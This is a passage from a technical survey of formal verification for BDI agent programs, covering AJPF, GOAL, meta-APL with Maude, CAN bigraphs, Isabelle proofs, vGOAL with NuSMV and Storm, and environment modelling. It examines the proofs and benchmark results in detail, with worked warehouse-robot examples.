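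The authors take these results as validating the exported model, at least for the properties they checked. The test is weak because the expected answer is the same number they put into the radar. It would catch an exporter that lost the probability or attached it to the wrong branch. A mission with two independent encounters would be a stronger test, since the right answer would be 0.81, which appears nowhere in the program.

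AJPF alone cannot compute probabilities, so the comparison used a different property: if the agent believes there will be a collision, it eventually evades. An agent with a broken radar also satisfies this property, since it never forms the belief. The printed formula also lacks an "always" at the front, so in ordinary LTL it would apply only at the first state of the run, before the agent has detected anything.

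Generating the models took from 1 second for 16 states to 19 seconds for 408. PRISM needed 1.3 seconds each time.

AJPF also branches when either of two agents could go next, and these branches have no probabilities because nobody knows how often the aircraft's agent will run before the air traffic controller's. The export always produces a discrete-time Markov chain, which needs a probability on every edge, but the published algorithm prints "the probability of that edge" without a rule for edges that have none. Giving the branches equal probabilities would add an assumption about scheduling. If the export produced a Markov decision process instead, PRISM could report the lowest and highest probability over all ways of making these choices.

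The algorithm also sets every proposition to false in the initial state. The larger aircraft agent starts out believing it is waiting at the ramp, so if node 0 already includes that belief, a property about it would begin with the wrong value.

### A checker built on the GOAL interpreter

Developers can connect a language's existing interpreter to AJPF, but they then lose the efficiency gains of the AIL classes. For GOAL, Dennis and colleagues wrote a new interpreter. In *Model checking agent programs by using the program interpreter* (2010), Jongmans, Hindriks and Van Riemsdijk instead used GOAL's existing interpreter. The interpreter computes the possible next states. A checker built on top of it turns the property into a Büchi automaton and tracks the states it has visited.

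Checking the interpreter itself removes the question Dennis and colleagues left open about GOAL, because there is no second set of rules to compare. Yang and Holvoet (2025) agree that sharing an interpreter gives a solid foundation for semantic equivalence. The checker also works directly with agent states, so it doesn't have to run each Java instruction on a slow virtual machine.

Jongmans and colleagues compared their checker with AIL and JPF, and with an approach based on the Maude model checker. Theirs was significantly faster than both, even though it used no techniques to reduce the number of states.

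Jongmans, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2012) added two such techniques in a follow-up paper, *State Space Reduction for Model Checking Agent Programs*. Property-based slicing removes the parts of a program that cannot affect the property being checked, and partial order reduction skips runs that differ only in the order of independent actions. They had to redefine both for agents, because an agent's state differs too much from that of an ordinary program. In their experiments, the savings were similar to those in traditional model checking.

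Slicing makes the model less general. If a robot's light has no effect on its deliveries, a slice for "eventually the robot delivers" can leave out the light, but the resulting model can't be used to check whether the light ever flashes. The slicing algorithm must also correctly identify which parts of the program affect each other, so an error in it could remove a fault from the model even though the check uses the real interpreter.

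According to Yang and Holvoet, the GOAL checker's main limitation is that it handles only a single agent. AJPF is slower, but Dennis and colleagues used it to check a system that combined agents written in three languages, Gwendolen, GOAL and SAAPL.

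## Proving a translation correct

The translators for AgentSpeak(F) and Brahms came with tests and informal comparisons, and the AIL interpreters came without proofs. Doan and colleagues translated Jason and 3APL programs into meta-APL and proved the translation correct. Such a proof is practical in meta-APL because the reasoning cycle is part of the program. *Meta-APL* (Doan, 2013) sets out the translation rule by rule and gives the longer version of the proof.

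### A reasoning cycle written as rules

A meta-APL agent's configuration has two main parts. The mental state is a collection of atoms, such as `belief(obstacle)`, each with its own identifier. The plan state is a collection of plan instances. Each instance records its remaining steps, the values of its variables, the atom that is the reason for it, and flags such as `intended` and `scheduled`.

An object rule creates a plan instance when its reason and context are true. A meta-rule changes atoms, plan instances or flags. In every cycle, the agent senses its environment and applies its rule sets in order, repeating each set until none of its rules apply. It then executes one step of every plan instance flagged as scheduled.

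Doan's version of Jason has no initial goals, so the warehouse robot again needs the extra plan that reacts to `+order` by setting the goal "deliver". The delivery plan translates piece by piece:

| Jason | Meta-APL |
|---|---|
| `+!deliver` | `atom(I, +goal(deliver)) : selected-event(I)` |
| `not obstacle` | `not belief(obstacle)` |
| `load; move` | `load; move` |

Together these make one object rule:

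```
atom(I, +goal(deliver)) : selected-event(I), not belief(obstacle)
    -> load; move
```

The translator also adds the atom `relevantEvent(+goal(deliver))` to the initial mental state to record that the agent has a plan for this kind of event.

Everything else that Jason's interpreter does is in a fixed set of meta-rules, which are the same for every Jason program. Three of them make the choices in each cycle:

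```
cycle(N), not selected-event(_), trigger-event(I)
    -> add-atom(selectedEvent(I,N))             (choose an event)

cycle(N), plan-at(I,N), not intention-at(_,N)
    -> set-state(I, intended)                   (choose a plan)

not state(_,scheduled), executable-intention(I), not state(I,failed)
    -> set-state(I, scheduled)                  (choose an intention)
```

The second rule, for instance, applies if the agent created plan instance I in the current cycle N and has not yet adopted any plan in that cycle. If several instances qualify, the agent can adopt any of them. A team that wants a different strategy can edit a rule like this one instead of overriding a Java method.

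Here are two successive cycles of the robot, with the pallet falling while it loads:

| Phase | Cycle that adopts the plan | Next cycle |
|---|---|---|
| sense | nothing new | adds `belief(obstacle)` and the event `+belief(obstacle)` |
| choose an event | `+goal(deliver)` | none, because no plan handles the new event |
| create plan instances | `load; move` | none |
| choose a plan | flags the instance `intended` | none |
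| choose an intention | flags the instance `scheduled` | flags the same instance `scheduled` |
| execute | `load` | `move` |

The context `not belief(obstacle)` appears only in the object rule, and the agent doesn't need that rule again once the plan instance exists. The translation therefore keeps the robot's fault.

### The theorem and its proof

According to the theorem, every Jason program is weakly bisimilar to its meta-APL translation. The comparison covers only beliefs, relevant events and unfinished intentions at the start of each cycle. It leaves out completed plans because Jason removes them at the end of a cycle, while the translation removes them early in the next. If `observe` returned completed plans too, the program and its translation would differ after every delivery.

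A direct proof would be awkward because one step in Jason may correspond to several steps in meta-APL or to none. Doan therefore first compares whole cycles, where a cycle is the finite sequence of steps from one cycle start to the next. Given the agent's state and percepts, a Jason cycle depends on at most three selections: an event, an applicable plan for it and an intention to execute. The translated agent makes the same three selections with the meta-rules above. Doan matches a Jason cycle with a translated cycle if they start in matching states and select the same event, plan and intention, and then has to show that both perform the same external action and end in matching states. If they do, the relation is a bisimulation between cycles, with each Jason cycle corresponding to one translated cycle.

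States in the middle of a cycle still need partners, and a general theorem supplies them. It relates a Jason state s to a translated state t if they lie in matching cycles and two conditions hold:

1. The two agents have performed the same external actions since the cycle began, and the observations at s and t are equal.
2. Every way of completing the cycle from s matches a way of completing it from t, and vice versa.

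The second condition takes account of when choices are made. Suppose the robot has two applicable delivery plans, one for each aisle. When Jason has selected the event but not the plan, the robot can still take either aisle. The partner of this Jason state can be the translated state just before the plan-choosing rule fires, but not one in which the left-aisle plan already has the flag `intended`, because only left-aisle cycles continue from there.

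It remains to show that the translated agent can answer every Jason step from s to s'. There are three cases:

- If the step is internal and s' is still inside the cycle, s' has a partner in the translated cycle. The translated agent either moves forward to this partner or, if it has already passed it, stays where it is. Doan shows that its current state is then a valid partner for s' too.
- If the step is an external action, the partner of s' must lie ahead of t, and the translated agent reaches it by performing the same action.
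- If the step ends the cycle, the translated agent runs to the end of its own cycle.

The argument in the other direction is the same with the roles exchanged. The theorem about cycles isn't specific to Jason, so Doan and colleagues reuse it for 3APL, whose three selections are a rule that proposes a plan for a goal, a rule that revises an existing plan, and an intention.

### Do "eventually" properties survive?

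Weak bisimulation alone doesn't preserve these properties, as the robot that skips its aisle check showed. But the proof establishes more than the theorem states. If one Jason cycle always corresponds to exactly one translated cycle, the translation cannot skip or insert a cycle. If we record one observation and one external action per cycle, the two agents therefore have the same sequences. "Eventually the robot moves" then has the same truth value for both agents, as does "eventually the robot believes p" if we read beliefs only at cycle starts. Properties that refer to the next cycle are also preserved.

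Doan doesn't draw this conclusion. It depends on every cycle finishing, because the proof matches only finite cycles. This is a reasonable assumption under Jason's rules. The interpreter can loop within a cycle while it looks for an event that has a plan, but it discards an event each time, so it eventually finds one or runs out of events.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies to single agents in a reduced version of Jason, without messages between agents or plans for handling failure. It assumes that the agent may select any pending event, so the translation allows extra runs for an agent with Jason's default functions.

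The thesis and the 2014 paper also treat initial beliefs and failed actions differently. In the paper, an initial belief comes with an event signalling it. In the thesis it doesn't, and the Jason agent starts with no pending events. A robot with the initial belief `order` would therefore deliver under the paper's translation but wait forever under the thesis's. If `load` fails, the thesis's meta-rules never schedule the plan again, whereas the paper's go on to `move`. The Jason rules in the thesis don't include failed actions, so its equivalence result holds only if we assume that actions always succeed.

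One case seems to be a counterexample to the theorem as published. Suppose an order arrives while a pallet is blocking the aisle. The robot sets the goal "deliver" and selects the event `+!deliver`, but its only plan for this event isn't applicable. Under the Jason rules in the thesis, the agent deletes an event when it selects it, so the delivery is lost. In meta-APL, selecting an event only adds a note that the agent selected it in this cycle. The event stays until a plan for it has finished, and no plan can start while the aisle is blocked. When someone removes the pallet, the translated agent can select the event again, and it then loads and moves, while the original agent does nothing.

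Both agents made the same selections in the blocked cycle (this event, no plan, no intention) but ended it in different states. None of the published meta-rules deletes the event. The user-defined sensing function could in principle delete it, but neither text describes using it for this. An additional meta-rule could remove the mismatch, but it would have to delete both the event and the intention waiting for the goal, because Jason loses both. Until such a rule is added, the theorem is safest for programs in which every event with a relevant plan also has an applicable one, for example because the last plan for each event has the context `true`.

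Oddly, the translation handles events other than new goals more like Jason's 2010 rules than like the rules in the thesis. Both the translation and the 2010 rules return such an event to the pending set.

### From meta-APL to Maude

Doan and colleagues check the translated programs with Maude, a tool for systems described by rewriting, which includes an LTL model checker. In Maude, the state of a system is an expression. Equations simplify the expression to a single result, and the checker doesn't examine the intermediate forms. Rewrite rules are the transitions, and the checker explores every way of applying them.

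The Maude version of meta-APL's semantics has about 60 equations and 15 rules, in roughly 300 lines. For each agent, the translator generates additional modules that contain its program.

The published proofs end at meta-APL's written semantics, and no theorem connects that semantics to the 300 lines of Maude code. Doan and colleagues give two reasons to trust the code anyway. Maude accepts any algebraic data type, provided the agent can reach only finitely many states, so rules with variables can be written in it almost unchanged, without the recoding that Promela required. The code can also be reused, since a new agent language needs a new translation into meta-APL and a new proof, but no change to what the checker runs.

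 Three hundred lines are few enough for one person to read against the semantics in a day.

They still leave room for important mistakes. Suppose someone wrote the choice between two applicable plans as an equation instead of a rule. Maude would simplify the expression to one of the two results, so the model would contain only the left aisle. Comparing the encoding with an existing implementation could expose such an error, but nobody had built an interpreter for meta-APL when Doan submitted the thesis.

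### Two robots on Mars

The test case was the pair of cleaning robots that Bordini and colleagues had checked with Spin. Robot r1 searches a grid on Mars for two pieces of garbage, and r2 burns them. Both robots were originally Jason agents. Doan and colleagues rewrote r2 in 3APL so that the system would use two languages, and translated both programs into meta-APL.

The timed property concerns r1's intention to continue checking the grid and its belief that it is doing so. In the easier version of the scenario, the garbage has fixed positions. In the harder version, it may start anywhere, so the model has many initial states.

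| Method | Programs | Garbage anywhere | Fixed positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin | both Jason | 65.8 seconds | 5.25 seconds |
| Java PathFinder | both Jason | over 18 hours | 76.3 seconds |
| AIL with AJPF | both Gwendolen | 9 hours | not given |
| Maude | Jason and 3APL | 362 seconds | 1.8 seconds |

Only the Maude times are new. The others come from earlier papers, and Doan and colleagues don't state the hardware for any of them. The programs also differ, as the second column shows. The models differ too, because the Promela translator always takes the first event and the first applicable plan, while the meta-APL translation leaves both choices open.

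Maude was about 90 times faster than the AIL. The AIL figure was only a few years old, so faster hardware can hardly explain such a large gap, though differences between the programs might explain part of it. Maude was almost three times faster than Spin with fixed positions, but more than five times slower with all positions. Spin's figures were at least eight years old by then, so it would probably have done better on equal machines. Going from fixed positions to all positions multiplied Maude's time by about 200 and Spin's by about 13, which suggests that Maude would fall further behind on larger problems, though this extrapolates from one scenario.

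Doan and colleagues report that all six properties published for the scenario in 2004 hold. In the Spin study described earlier, one of six properties failed, because r1 can go on believing in garbage that r2 has just burned. The two studies may not have checked the same six properties. If they did, the Spin model allows this run and the other model does not, and someone should find out why before comparing their speed.

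The theorem also doesn't fully cover this experiment, because it matches one agent with one translation, while the Mars robots share an environment that each of them changes. Their joint behaviour probably matches too, since the cycles match one for one, but showing this requires an argument about how the two agents' steps interleave.

### CAN as a graph

*Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) uses CAN (Conceptual Agent Notation), a BDI language that extends AgentSpeak with declarative goals, concurrency and failure recovery. The paper represents a CAN agent as a bigraph, a graph whose nodes can be nested and whose links can join nodes regardless of nesting. An intention is a node that contains its remaining steps and is linked to the event that triggered it. The paper translates CAN's semantic rules into rewriting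 rules, which replace one pattern in the graph with another. The BigraphER tool applies these rules in every possible way and exports the resulting transition system to PRISM.

The paper extends CAN so that people can see what an agent is doing. The original rules drop any intention that cannot continue, whether it has succeeded or failed, so an observer can't tell the two apart. The new rules give each event a status of pending, active, success or failure. In the example, an unmanned aircraft retrieves an object by one of three routes, returns to base if a sensor fails, and lands if the engine fails. The example's transition system has 44 states, and all the properties checked hold. One of these properties is that if the agent completes an intention, the corresponding event eventually has the status "success". The printed formula has no "always" in front, so read strictly it applies only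 to the first state, when the agent hasn't completed anything.

A proof of faithfulness would have to show that every CAN step corresponds to some sequence of graph rewrites, and that the rewrites produce no other steps. Archibald and colleagues mention many internal states that BigraphER builds but omits from the final transition system. Omitting them is safe only if the hidden rewrites always finish and never settle a choice that CAN leaves open.

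The 2021 paper contains no such proof. It takes the encoding of the original CAN rules from earlier work, and a proof for that encoding would not automatically cover the new status rules. The results therefore depend on the correctness of the extended encoding, BigraphER and PRISM. They also concern CAN's written semantics, which deliberately omits implementation details such as data structures, so extending them to a deployed agent would require a separate argument.

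### GOAL in a proof assistant

A proof assistant is a program in which people write proofs and a small trusted component, the kernel, checks every step. In *Towards Verifying GOAL Agents in Isabelle/HOL*, Alexander Birch Jensen (2021) argues that the reliability of verification tools should rest on this kind of checking rather than on tests. (This is not the Jensen who worked on AORTA.) For example, Isabelle would not have accepted a proof that skipped the case of the blocked delivery above.

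De Boer and colleagues had published a proof theory along with GOAL and used it to prove an example program correct on paper. Jensen, in *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents*, rebuilds this framework in about 2,400 lines of Isabelle. The beliefs Σ and goals Γ in an agent's state must satisfy three conditions:

```
Σ is consistent
no goal in Γ already follows from Σ
no goal in Γ is a contradiction
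```

The rule "if φ holds, do a" gives a transition from one state to another when the agent has this rule, φ is true in the first state, and doing a in that state produces the second. The meaning of the agent is the set of its fair traces, as in the published semantics.

Jensen uses these definitions to prove that the framework's logic is sound, meaning that whatever its proof rules derive about a valid state is true in the semantics. A user describes what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged, then proves temporal properties from these descriptions. This approach has no verification model to match against the program and no limit on the number of states. Its drawback is the human effort it requires. The worked example, a simple agent from a block-delivery test environment called BW4T, takes another 1,100 lines, and Jensen acknowledges that using a proof assistant requires expert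 knowledge.

Isabelle checks that the theorems follow from the definitions. It can't check that the definitions describe GOAL, so a person has to compare them with the published semantics. The proof also doesn't cover the GOAL interpreter or the step from program text to the logic. Jensen outlined a mechanical transformation for that step in earlier work but did not formalise it in Isabelle, and the BW4T agent is a considerably simplified version of real program code.

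The framework also assumes that only the agent's own actions change its mental state, so the agent cannot receive percepts. A GOAL version of the warehouse robot could start with a clear aisle, load and move, but it could never come to believe that a pallet had fallen. One could then prove in Jensen's logic that the robot never moves while believing there is an obstacle, even if the programmer had forgotten to attach `not obstacle` to `move`.

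## Generating the model with the language's own interpreter

AJPF and the GOAL checker of Jongmans and colleagues compute an agent's next states by running an interpreter, and Doan's translation comes with an equivalence theorem. Yang and Holvoet aim to combine these two features in vGOAL, their language derived from GOAL. Their translator calls the interpreter's decision procedure to compute each next state, and they offer a proof that the resulting transition system is bisimilar to the program. They then pass this system to the existing checkers NuSMV and Storm.

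### What a vGOAL state records

A vGOAL agent has a queue of goals and works only on the first. Yang and Holvoet's *vGOAL* defines the agent's reasoning cycle as a series of logical deductions. The interpreter derives the agent's current beliefs from stored facts and rules, then the actions that these beliefs and the first goal permit. If no actions are permitted, it derives messages to send to other agents. It also processes incoming messages, which can change beliefs and goals. Variables range over finite domains and rules cannot depend on their own negation, so each deduction has a single definite result.

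Like GOAL, vGOAL has no half-executed plans to record. A vGOAL state consists of each agent's beliefs and first goal. It leaves out the rest of the goal queue and any messages waiting for a reply, although both can affect what the agent does next.

### Three deliveries

Suppose the warehouse robot's queue is g1, g1, g2, where g1 is a delivery from station 3 and g2 is a delivery from station 4. Each delivery takes two actions, `pick` and `drop`. While the robot carries a load, it also has the subgoal of reaching the drop-off point.

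| Configuration | Carrying a load | Queue | State in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | g1, g1, g2 | a |
| 2 | yes | g1, g1, g2 | b |
| 3 | no | g1, g2 | a |
| 4 | yes | g1, g2 | b |
| 5 | no | g2 | c |
| 6 | yes | g2 | d |
| 7 | no | empty | f |

The translator's Algorithm 1 works in rounds and stores the successors of every state it has processed:

1. State a is new. The decision procedure returns `pick`, which leads to b.
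2. State b is new. `drop` completes the first delivery, and the next goal is g1 again, so the robot is back in a.
3. State a has a stored successor, b, so the algorithm reuses it without calling the decision procedure.
4. State b has a stored successor too, a. The goal in a is one of the robot's original goals, with no subgoal, which the algorithm takes as a sign that the robot has just finished a delivery. It replaces this goal with the next one in the queue, g2, and adds a transition from b to c.
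5. In the remaining rounds, c leads to d and d leads to f, where the robot has no goals and the search ends.

The result has five states for the robot's seven configurations:

```
a --pick--> b
b --drop--> a
b --drop--> c
c --pick--> d
d --drop--> f
```

### Runs the robot cannot make

The robot has only one run: a, b, a, b, c, d, f. The model has this run, but it can also go to c the first time it reaches b, which skips a delivery, or keep returning from b to a forever.

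A property that must hold in every individual state, such as "the robot never carries a load with a low battery", is true of the model exactly when it is true of the robot, because every configuration the robot reaches has a state in the model and every state in the model stands for a configuration the robot reaches. Checking properties about the order of events can raise false alarms. For example, the robot never starts on station 4 before making two deliveries from station 3, but the model allows it to.

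"Eventually the robot has no goals left" also raises a false alarm, because of the loop between a and b.

A claim that some run exists can hold in the model but not in the program, which is the more dangerous kind of error. In the largest warehouse scenario, two of the robots have the queue g1, g2, g1. Suppose the dock at station 4 is faulty, so every visit causes an error from which the robot recovers. Neither robot can then finish its queue without an error. But once the model merges the two g1 deliveries, `drop` can lead from the first one straight to the end, so the model has an error-free run with a single delivery.

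Yang and Holvoet check a property of this kind, that some run reaches the end without any errors. They write it once for each checker:

```
NuSMV:  EG (no error -> EF finished)
Storm:  P > 0 [ no error U (no error and finished) ]
```

The Storm formula expresses the intended property. It is false for the robot with the faulty dock, but it would pass on the merged model. The NuSMV formula requires only that there be a run on which every error-free state can still lead to the end, possibly through errors. It is true for this robot even without merging. The two formulas therefore give different results on the unmerged model, although Yang and Holvoet state that they always give the same result.

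### What the bisimulation theorem compares

According to the theorem, Algorithm 1 generates a transition system that is bisimilar to the semantics of any vGOAL specification, for any number of agents. The proof represents the states on both sides as beliefs plus the first goal, so it compares the model with states whose queues have already been removed.

Queues matter again when the algorithm reuses stored successors. The proof allows two equal states to have different queues in this case. Its argument is that the algorithm corrects the next goal to fit the queue, which shows that the model has the transition the robot needs. The proof relies on symmetry for the opposite direction, that the robot can match every move of the model. But the algorithm keeps the old transition from b to a when it adds the one from b to c. In configuration 2, the robot can only go on to a second g1, while the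 model can also go to c.

If we compare the model with full configurations, it simulates the robot in this example but is not bisimilar to it. No relation between the two can be a bisimulation, because the model can finish after two deliveries, while the robot always makes three.

vGOAL's interpreter brings the next goal in the queue into focus. The rules in Yang and Holvoet's language definition can add a goal to the current ones or drop one, but none of them does this, and the published states contain no queue. One could argue that the theorem is therefore right about the semantics as published. That reading makes it easier to defend but less useful, because the running robot follows the interpreter.

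Even the simulation needs an assumption about Algorithm 1. If actions can fail, two branches of the search may reach the same state in the same round, one with two deliveries left and the other with one. The algorithm keeps a set of current states, so this state appears only once, and the pseudocode doesn't specify which branch's queue to continue with. If the program kept only one queue, the model could lack some of the robot's runs, and proofs of "always" properties would no longer be safe.

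Adding the position in the queue to each state would remove the problem but make the model larger. A robot with n deliveries from station 3 has 2n + 1 configurations, while the merged model has three states however large n is. Yang and Holvoet (2025), in *Efficient Model Checking with Semantically-Equivalent Models for vGOAL*, tested 30 scenarios and found that the number of states levels off as the number of goals increases. They leave the explanation to future work. Omitting the queue position probably explains much of this, since one more delivery adds no new states to a model that doesn't record how many remain.

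### The earlier translator for GOAL

The difficulty with queues arose only when the method was extended to several goals. Yang and Holvoet's earlier workshop paper, *Making Model Checking Feasible for GOAL* (2022), translated GOAL programs with one agent and one goal, again by deducing every permitted action in each state. With one goal, a state needs to include only the agent's beliefs.

According to their theorem, the algorithm generates an equivalent transition system for any program with at least one run that achieves the goal. This conflicts with the algorithm's final test, which returns no model unless every state in the last round of the search is the goal state. Suppose a robot can take either of two aisles, and after two moves it has either delivered its load or got stuck. It has a successful run, so by the theorem the algorithm should return a model, but it returns none. If the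 robot gets stuck after one move instead, the last round contains only the goal state, and the algorithm returns a model that includes the dead end. The proof covers only runs that achieve the goal, so it doesn't apply to the dead end, which is the part a safety engineer would most want to examine.

The test also requires the agent's stored beliefs to equal the goal exactly. This suits the paper's examples, in which an agent rearranges blocks on a table and the goal specifies where every block should be. A robot whose only goal is to reach the drop-off point would usually have other beliefs too, so it would fail the test even after arriving.

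The models in these examples grew from 3 states for two blocks to 6,330 for twenty. Yang and Holvoet conclude that growth can be controlled if the rules permit only actions that lead towards the goal. The last few examples are less encouraging, since the models grew from 636 states for seventeen blocks to 6,330 for twenty, though there was only one example of each size.

*Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* (2022) proposed extending the approach to several agents and goals. Yang and Holvoet's (2024) journal article, which has the same title as the workshop paper, extends the approach to single-agent systems in general and adds a translation to PRISM.

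### From free choices to probabilities

Algorithm 2 turns the transition system into a Markov chain for Storm. A vGOAL specification can list the probability of an action's outcome. The algorithm weights each transition by the product of its actions' listed probabilities, using 1 for any action without a listed probability. If the weights of the transitions out of a state don't sum to 1, it divides each by their sum.

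Suppose the robot can take the left or the right aisle, and neither action is listed:

| Action | Weight | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| `left` | 1 | 0.5 |
| `right` | 1 | 0.5 |

If the right aisle leads to a collision, Storm reports a collision probability of 0.5, although nobody supplied that number. If the interpreter always takes the first permitted action, the true probability is 0 or 1, depending on the order of the actions. A Markov decision process would leave the choice unresolved, so Storm could report a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1, which is all that the specification supports. AJPF's export to PRISM raised the same problem for choices between agents.

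The rescaled numbers also depend on how many outcomes an action has. Suppose `left` has two listed outcomes, success with probability 0.9 and failure with probability 0.1, while `right` has two unlisted outcomes. The weights are 0.9, 0.1, 1 and 1, so the robot takes the left aisle with probability 1/3. Listing the outcomes of `right` as well would raise this to 1/2 without changing how the robot chooses.

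Merged states distort the probabilities further. State b in the delivery example has two transitions for `drop`, and each receives probability 0.5. In the Markov chain, the robot makes its second delivery from station 3 with probability 0.5, although the real robot always makes that delivery. Even probabilities that the engineer measured can change. If `drop` fails one time in ten and leaves the robot carrying its load, the weights out of b are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and normalizing them reduces the probability of failure to about 0.05.

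A second theorem states that this Markov chain is equivalent to the program under probabilistic bisimulation. The proof takes the program's probabilities from the same list as the chain's and matches them one for one, so it doesn't show that these probabilities describe how the agent chooses. The printed algorithm resets the running sum only once, before the first state, so the probabilities out of later states wouldn't sum to 1. This is probably a misprint.

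None of this undermines the two properties that Yang and Holvoet checked with Storm. One requires safety with probability 1 and the other requires a successful run with probability above 0, so both depend only on which transitions are possible. Checking a claim such as "the robot finishes without an error in 95% of runs" would require the actual transition probabilities.

### When the interpreter and the checker disagreed

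The proof of the bisimulation theorem relies on the interpreter implementing vGOAL's semantics, which Yang and Holvoet state without proving. They note that the translator uses the same code as the interpreter to process a new state. Sharing code does prevent many mistakes. If a rule for choosing actions has a bug, the model has the same bug, and the checker can find its consequences.

But the interpreter and the checker shared only the code that updates each agent. They combined these updates differently, which caused the mismatch that Yang and Holvoet reported in 2025. The interpreter moved to the next state as soon as one agent had finished its action, while the checker waited until all of them had.

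In their example, two robots are heading to Location 5, each through a different intermediate location. Whichever asks first gets access to it, and robot 1 has priority if they ask at the same time. With the interpreter, whichever robot reaches its intermediate location first goes on to Location 5. In the model, both robots always reach their intermediate locations at the same time, so robot 1 always wins. A checker would therefore confirm that robot 2 never enters Location 5 before robot 1, but the actual robots could violate this.

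This mismatch is more serious than the merged queues, because the model lacks a run that the robots can perform. The 2024 theorem could not reveal it, since the proof treats the interpreter and the semantics as the same thing.

Yang and Holvoet could have changed the checker to follow the interpreter, but they expected the number of states to grow exponentially, so they instead changed the interpreter to wait for every agent. The language definition partly supports this choice, since it specifies that the system's state updates only after all agents have completed their reasoning cycles. However, the change introduces the assumption that every real action ends in success or failure, as it does in the model. If a real robot stalls and never reports either, the new interpreter keeps all the others waiting.

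Waiting also slows the robots, so Yang and Holvoet split long journeys into short moves. In a warehouse with three robots, this cut the time spent moving in the longest run from 26 units to 17. The model grew from 1,186 states to 2,635, and model checking took 219 seconds instead of 41. Both versions used the new interpreter, so the figures don't show whether the robots are faster or slower than under the old one.

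*Efficient Model Checking with Semantically-Equivalent Models for vGOAL* appeared later that year. Yang and Holvoet again argue that the model reflects the program's exact behaviour because the two share their update code, but they cite the 2023 interpreter, which had turned out to differ. They also say a bisimulation can establish the equivalence, but the short paper contains no proof.

The match matters because the interpreter controls real robots. *Developing a Safe Autonomous Logistic System with vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2025) describes a demonstration that used probabilistic model checking to arrive at a sound specification. The interpreter then ran that specification to make the decisions for three mobile robots.

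### Three robots in a warehouse

Yang and Holvoet's main experiment also used a warehouse with three mobile robots, which carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to one drop-off station and need permission to enter most locations. The robots can pick, drop, charge and move, and any of these actions can fail. Some failures are recoverable, such as a docking error, but others put the robot out of action. The safety requirements concern battery levels and avoiding unsafe areas.

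The times are in seconds, on a 2020 laptop:

| Goals of the three robots | States | Generating the NuSMV input | Checking with NuSMV | Checking with Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 / g1 / g1 | 1,799 | 90 | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| g1, g1 / g1, g1 / g1, g1 | 8,484 | 1,067 | 28 | 62 |
| g1, g2 / g2, g1 / g1, g2 | 22,572 | 6,320 | 225 | 348 |
| g1, g2, g1 / g2, g1, g1 / g1, g2, g1 | 45,743 | 25,023 | 1,461 | 2,153 |

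Generating the largest model took about 17 times as long as checking it with NuSMV, so a faster checker would save little time. From the first row to the last, the number of states grew by a factor of 25 and the generation time by a factor of 277. The 2025 version of the translator addresses generation. Yang and Holvoet say that its computation grows with the number of states alone, rather than with the number of goals times the number of states.

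The translator is faster than AJPF, but the margin is hard to judge because the two were tested on different programs and AJPF ran on a computer about a decade older. The translator took under two hours to generate the 22,652 states of another scenario in the same experiment, whereas AJPF took nine hours for a cleaning-robot model of about the same size.

The quick search for errors, which replaces the single model with several small ones, took much less time. For the largest scenario, generating all eleven small models took 1,462 seconds and checking them took 40 seconds.

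Yang and Holvoet offer a proof that removing repeated goals from a single robot's queue, as the search does, never changes the set of states. The proof assumes that the robot starts a repeated goal with the same beliefs as before, which is plausible in their warehouse, where every delivery ends at the same station. The assumption fails for a robot that patrols points A, B, C and then B again. The search shortens this queue to A, B, C, so the model omits the drive from C back to B, and the search won't detect whether that stretch of floor is unsafe.

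## Modelling the world the agent acts in

A verification model can reproduce an agent program exactly and still lead to a false verdict if it misrepresents the agent's environment. The agent's next step depends on what it perceives, when messages reach it and whether its actions succeed. The program contains none of this information, so the checker needs an environment model to supply it. The environment model is the part of the verification model that represents everything outside the agent.

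Suppose the environment model lets pallets fall only before the warehouse robot starts loading. If a pallet falls, the robot never adopts its plan, and otherwise it delivers down a clear aisle. The checker therefore reports that the robot never moves while believing there is an obstacle. Every rule of the interpreter is correct in this model, but the real robot can still drive at a pallet, because real pallets can also fall during loading.

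### Four kinds of environment model

| Percepts come from | Real runs it can miss | Impossible runs it can add |
|---|---|---|
| a hand-written simulator | situations its author did not program, such as a second pallet | effects of simplified physics, such as a robot that stops instantly |
| a free choice of any listed percepts at any time | those with percepts that nobody listed, such as a forklift | a pallet that appears and vanishes in every cycle |
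| a free choice within stated assumptions | every run that breaks an assumption | odd sequences that the assumptions still allow |
| a probability distribution | those with events whose probability is set to 0 | those with impossible events whose probability is above 0 |

The unrestricted free choice is the safest basis for "always" properties because it over-approximates what the listed percepts can do. It is a poor basis for "eventually" properties because it allows the aisle to stay blocked forever. It is also large, since twenty yes-or-no percepts have over a million combinations each time the agent looks.

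A model can assign wrong probabilities without leaving out any possible run. Suppose the robot has two sensors that each miss one pallet in ten. If the model treats the misses as independent, it gives a probability of one in a hundred that both sensors miss the same pallet. But if the misses are caused by dust that always covers both sensors at once, the true probability is one in ten.

### Separating control from decisions

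A satellite or a car is a hybrid system, in which software makes discrete decisions and a controller continuously adjusts thrusters or brakes. Engineers often model both together as a hybrid automaton, whose states contain differential equations, but these models scale badly as the decisions become more complex. Dennis, Fisher, Lincoln, Lisitsa and Veres instead check the decisions separately, in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*.

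Their design places an abstraction engine between the controller and the agent. It turns measurements, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, into beliefs, such as "thruster x is broken". The agent never sees the numbers, so the verification can leave out the controller and the physics. It proceeds as follows:

1. Read the abstraction engine's code and list every belief it can pass to the agent. For messages, read the code of the other agents.
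2. Run the agent in AJPF with an environment that picks beliefs and messages from these lists at random, so that AJPF explores every pick.
3. Write any assumptions about the rest of the system as formulas, and check "if the assumptions hold, so does the property".
4. Combine the result by logical deduction with separate results about the controller, the sensors and other agents.

If engineers learn more about the environment, they can revise the assumptions, whereas a change to the agent means running AJPF again.

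The random environment is less general than it sounds, because the team limited the search by assuming that reasoning takes no time, so percepts change only when the agent acts. If a robot looked down the aisle, spent three cycles updating its beliefs and then moved, no pallet could fall in the model during those cycles.

The method also changes the kind of property being checked. "Nothing bad ever happens" becomes a claim about what the agent believes, so a robot with a dead sensor can pass, as the aircraft with the broken radar did. Getting back to facts requires further assumptions, which a search-and-rescue example illustrates. A robot looks for a buried person on a grid of nine squares. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it eventually believes it has been in every square. The team then added three assumptions:

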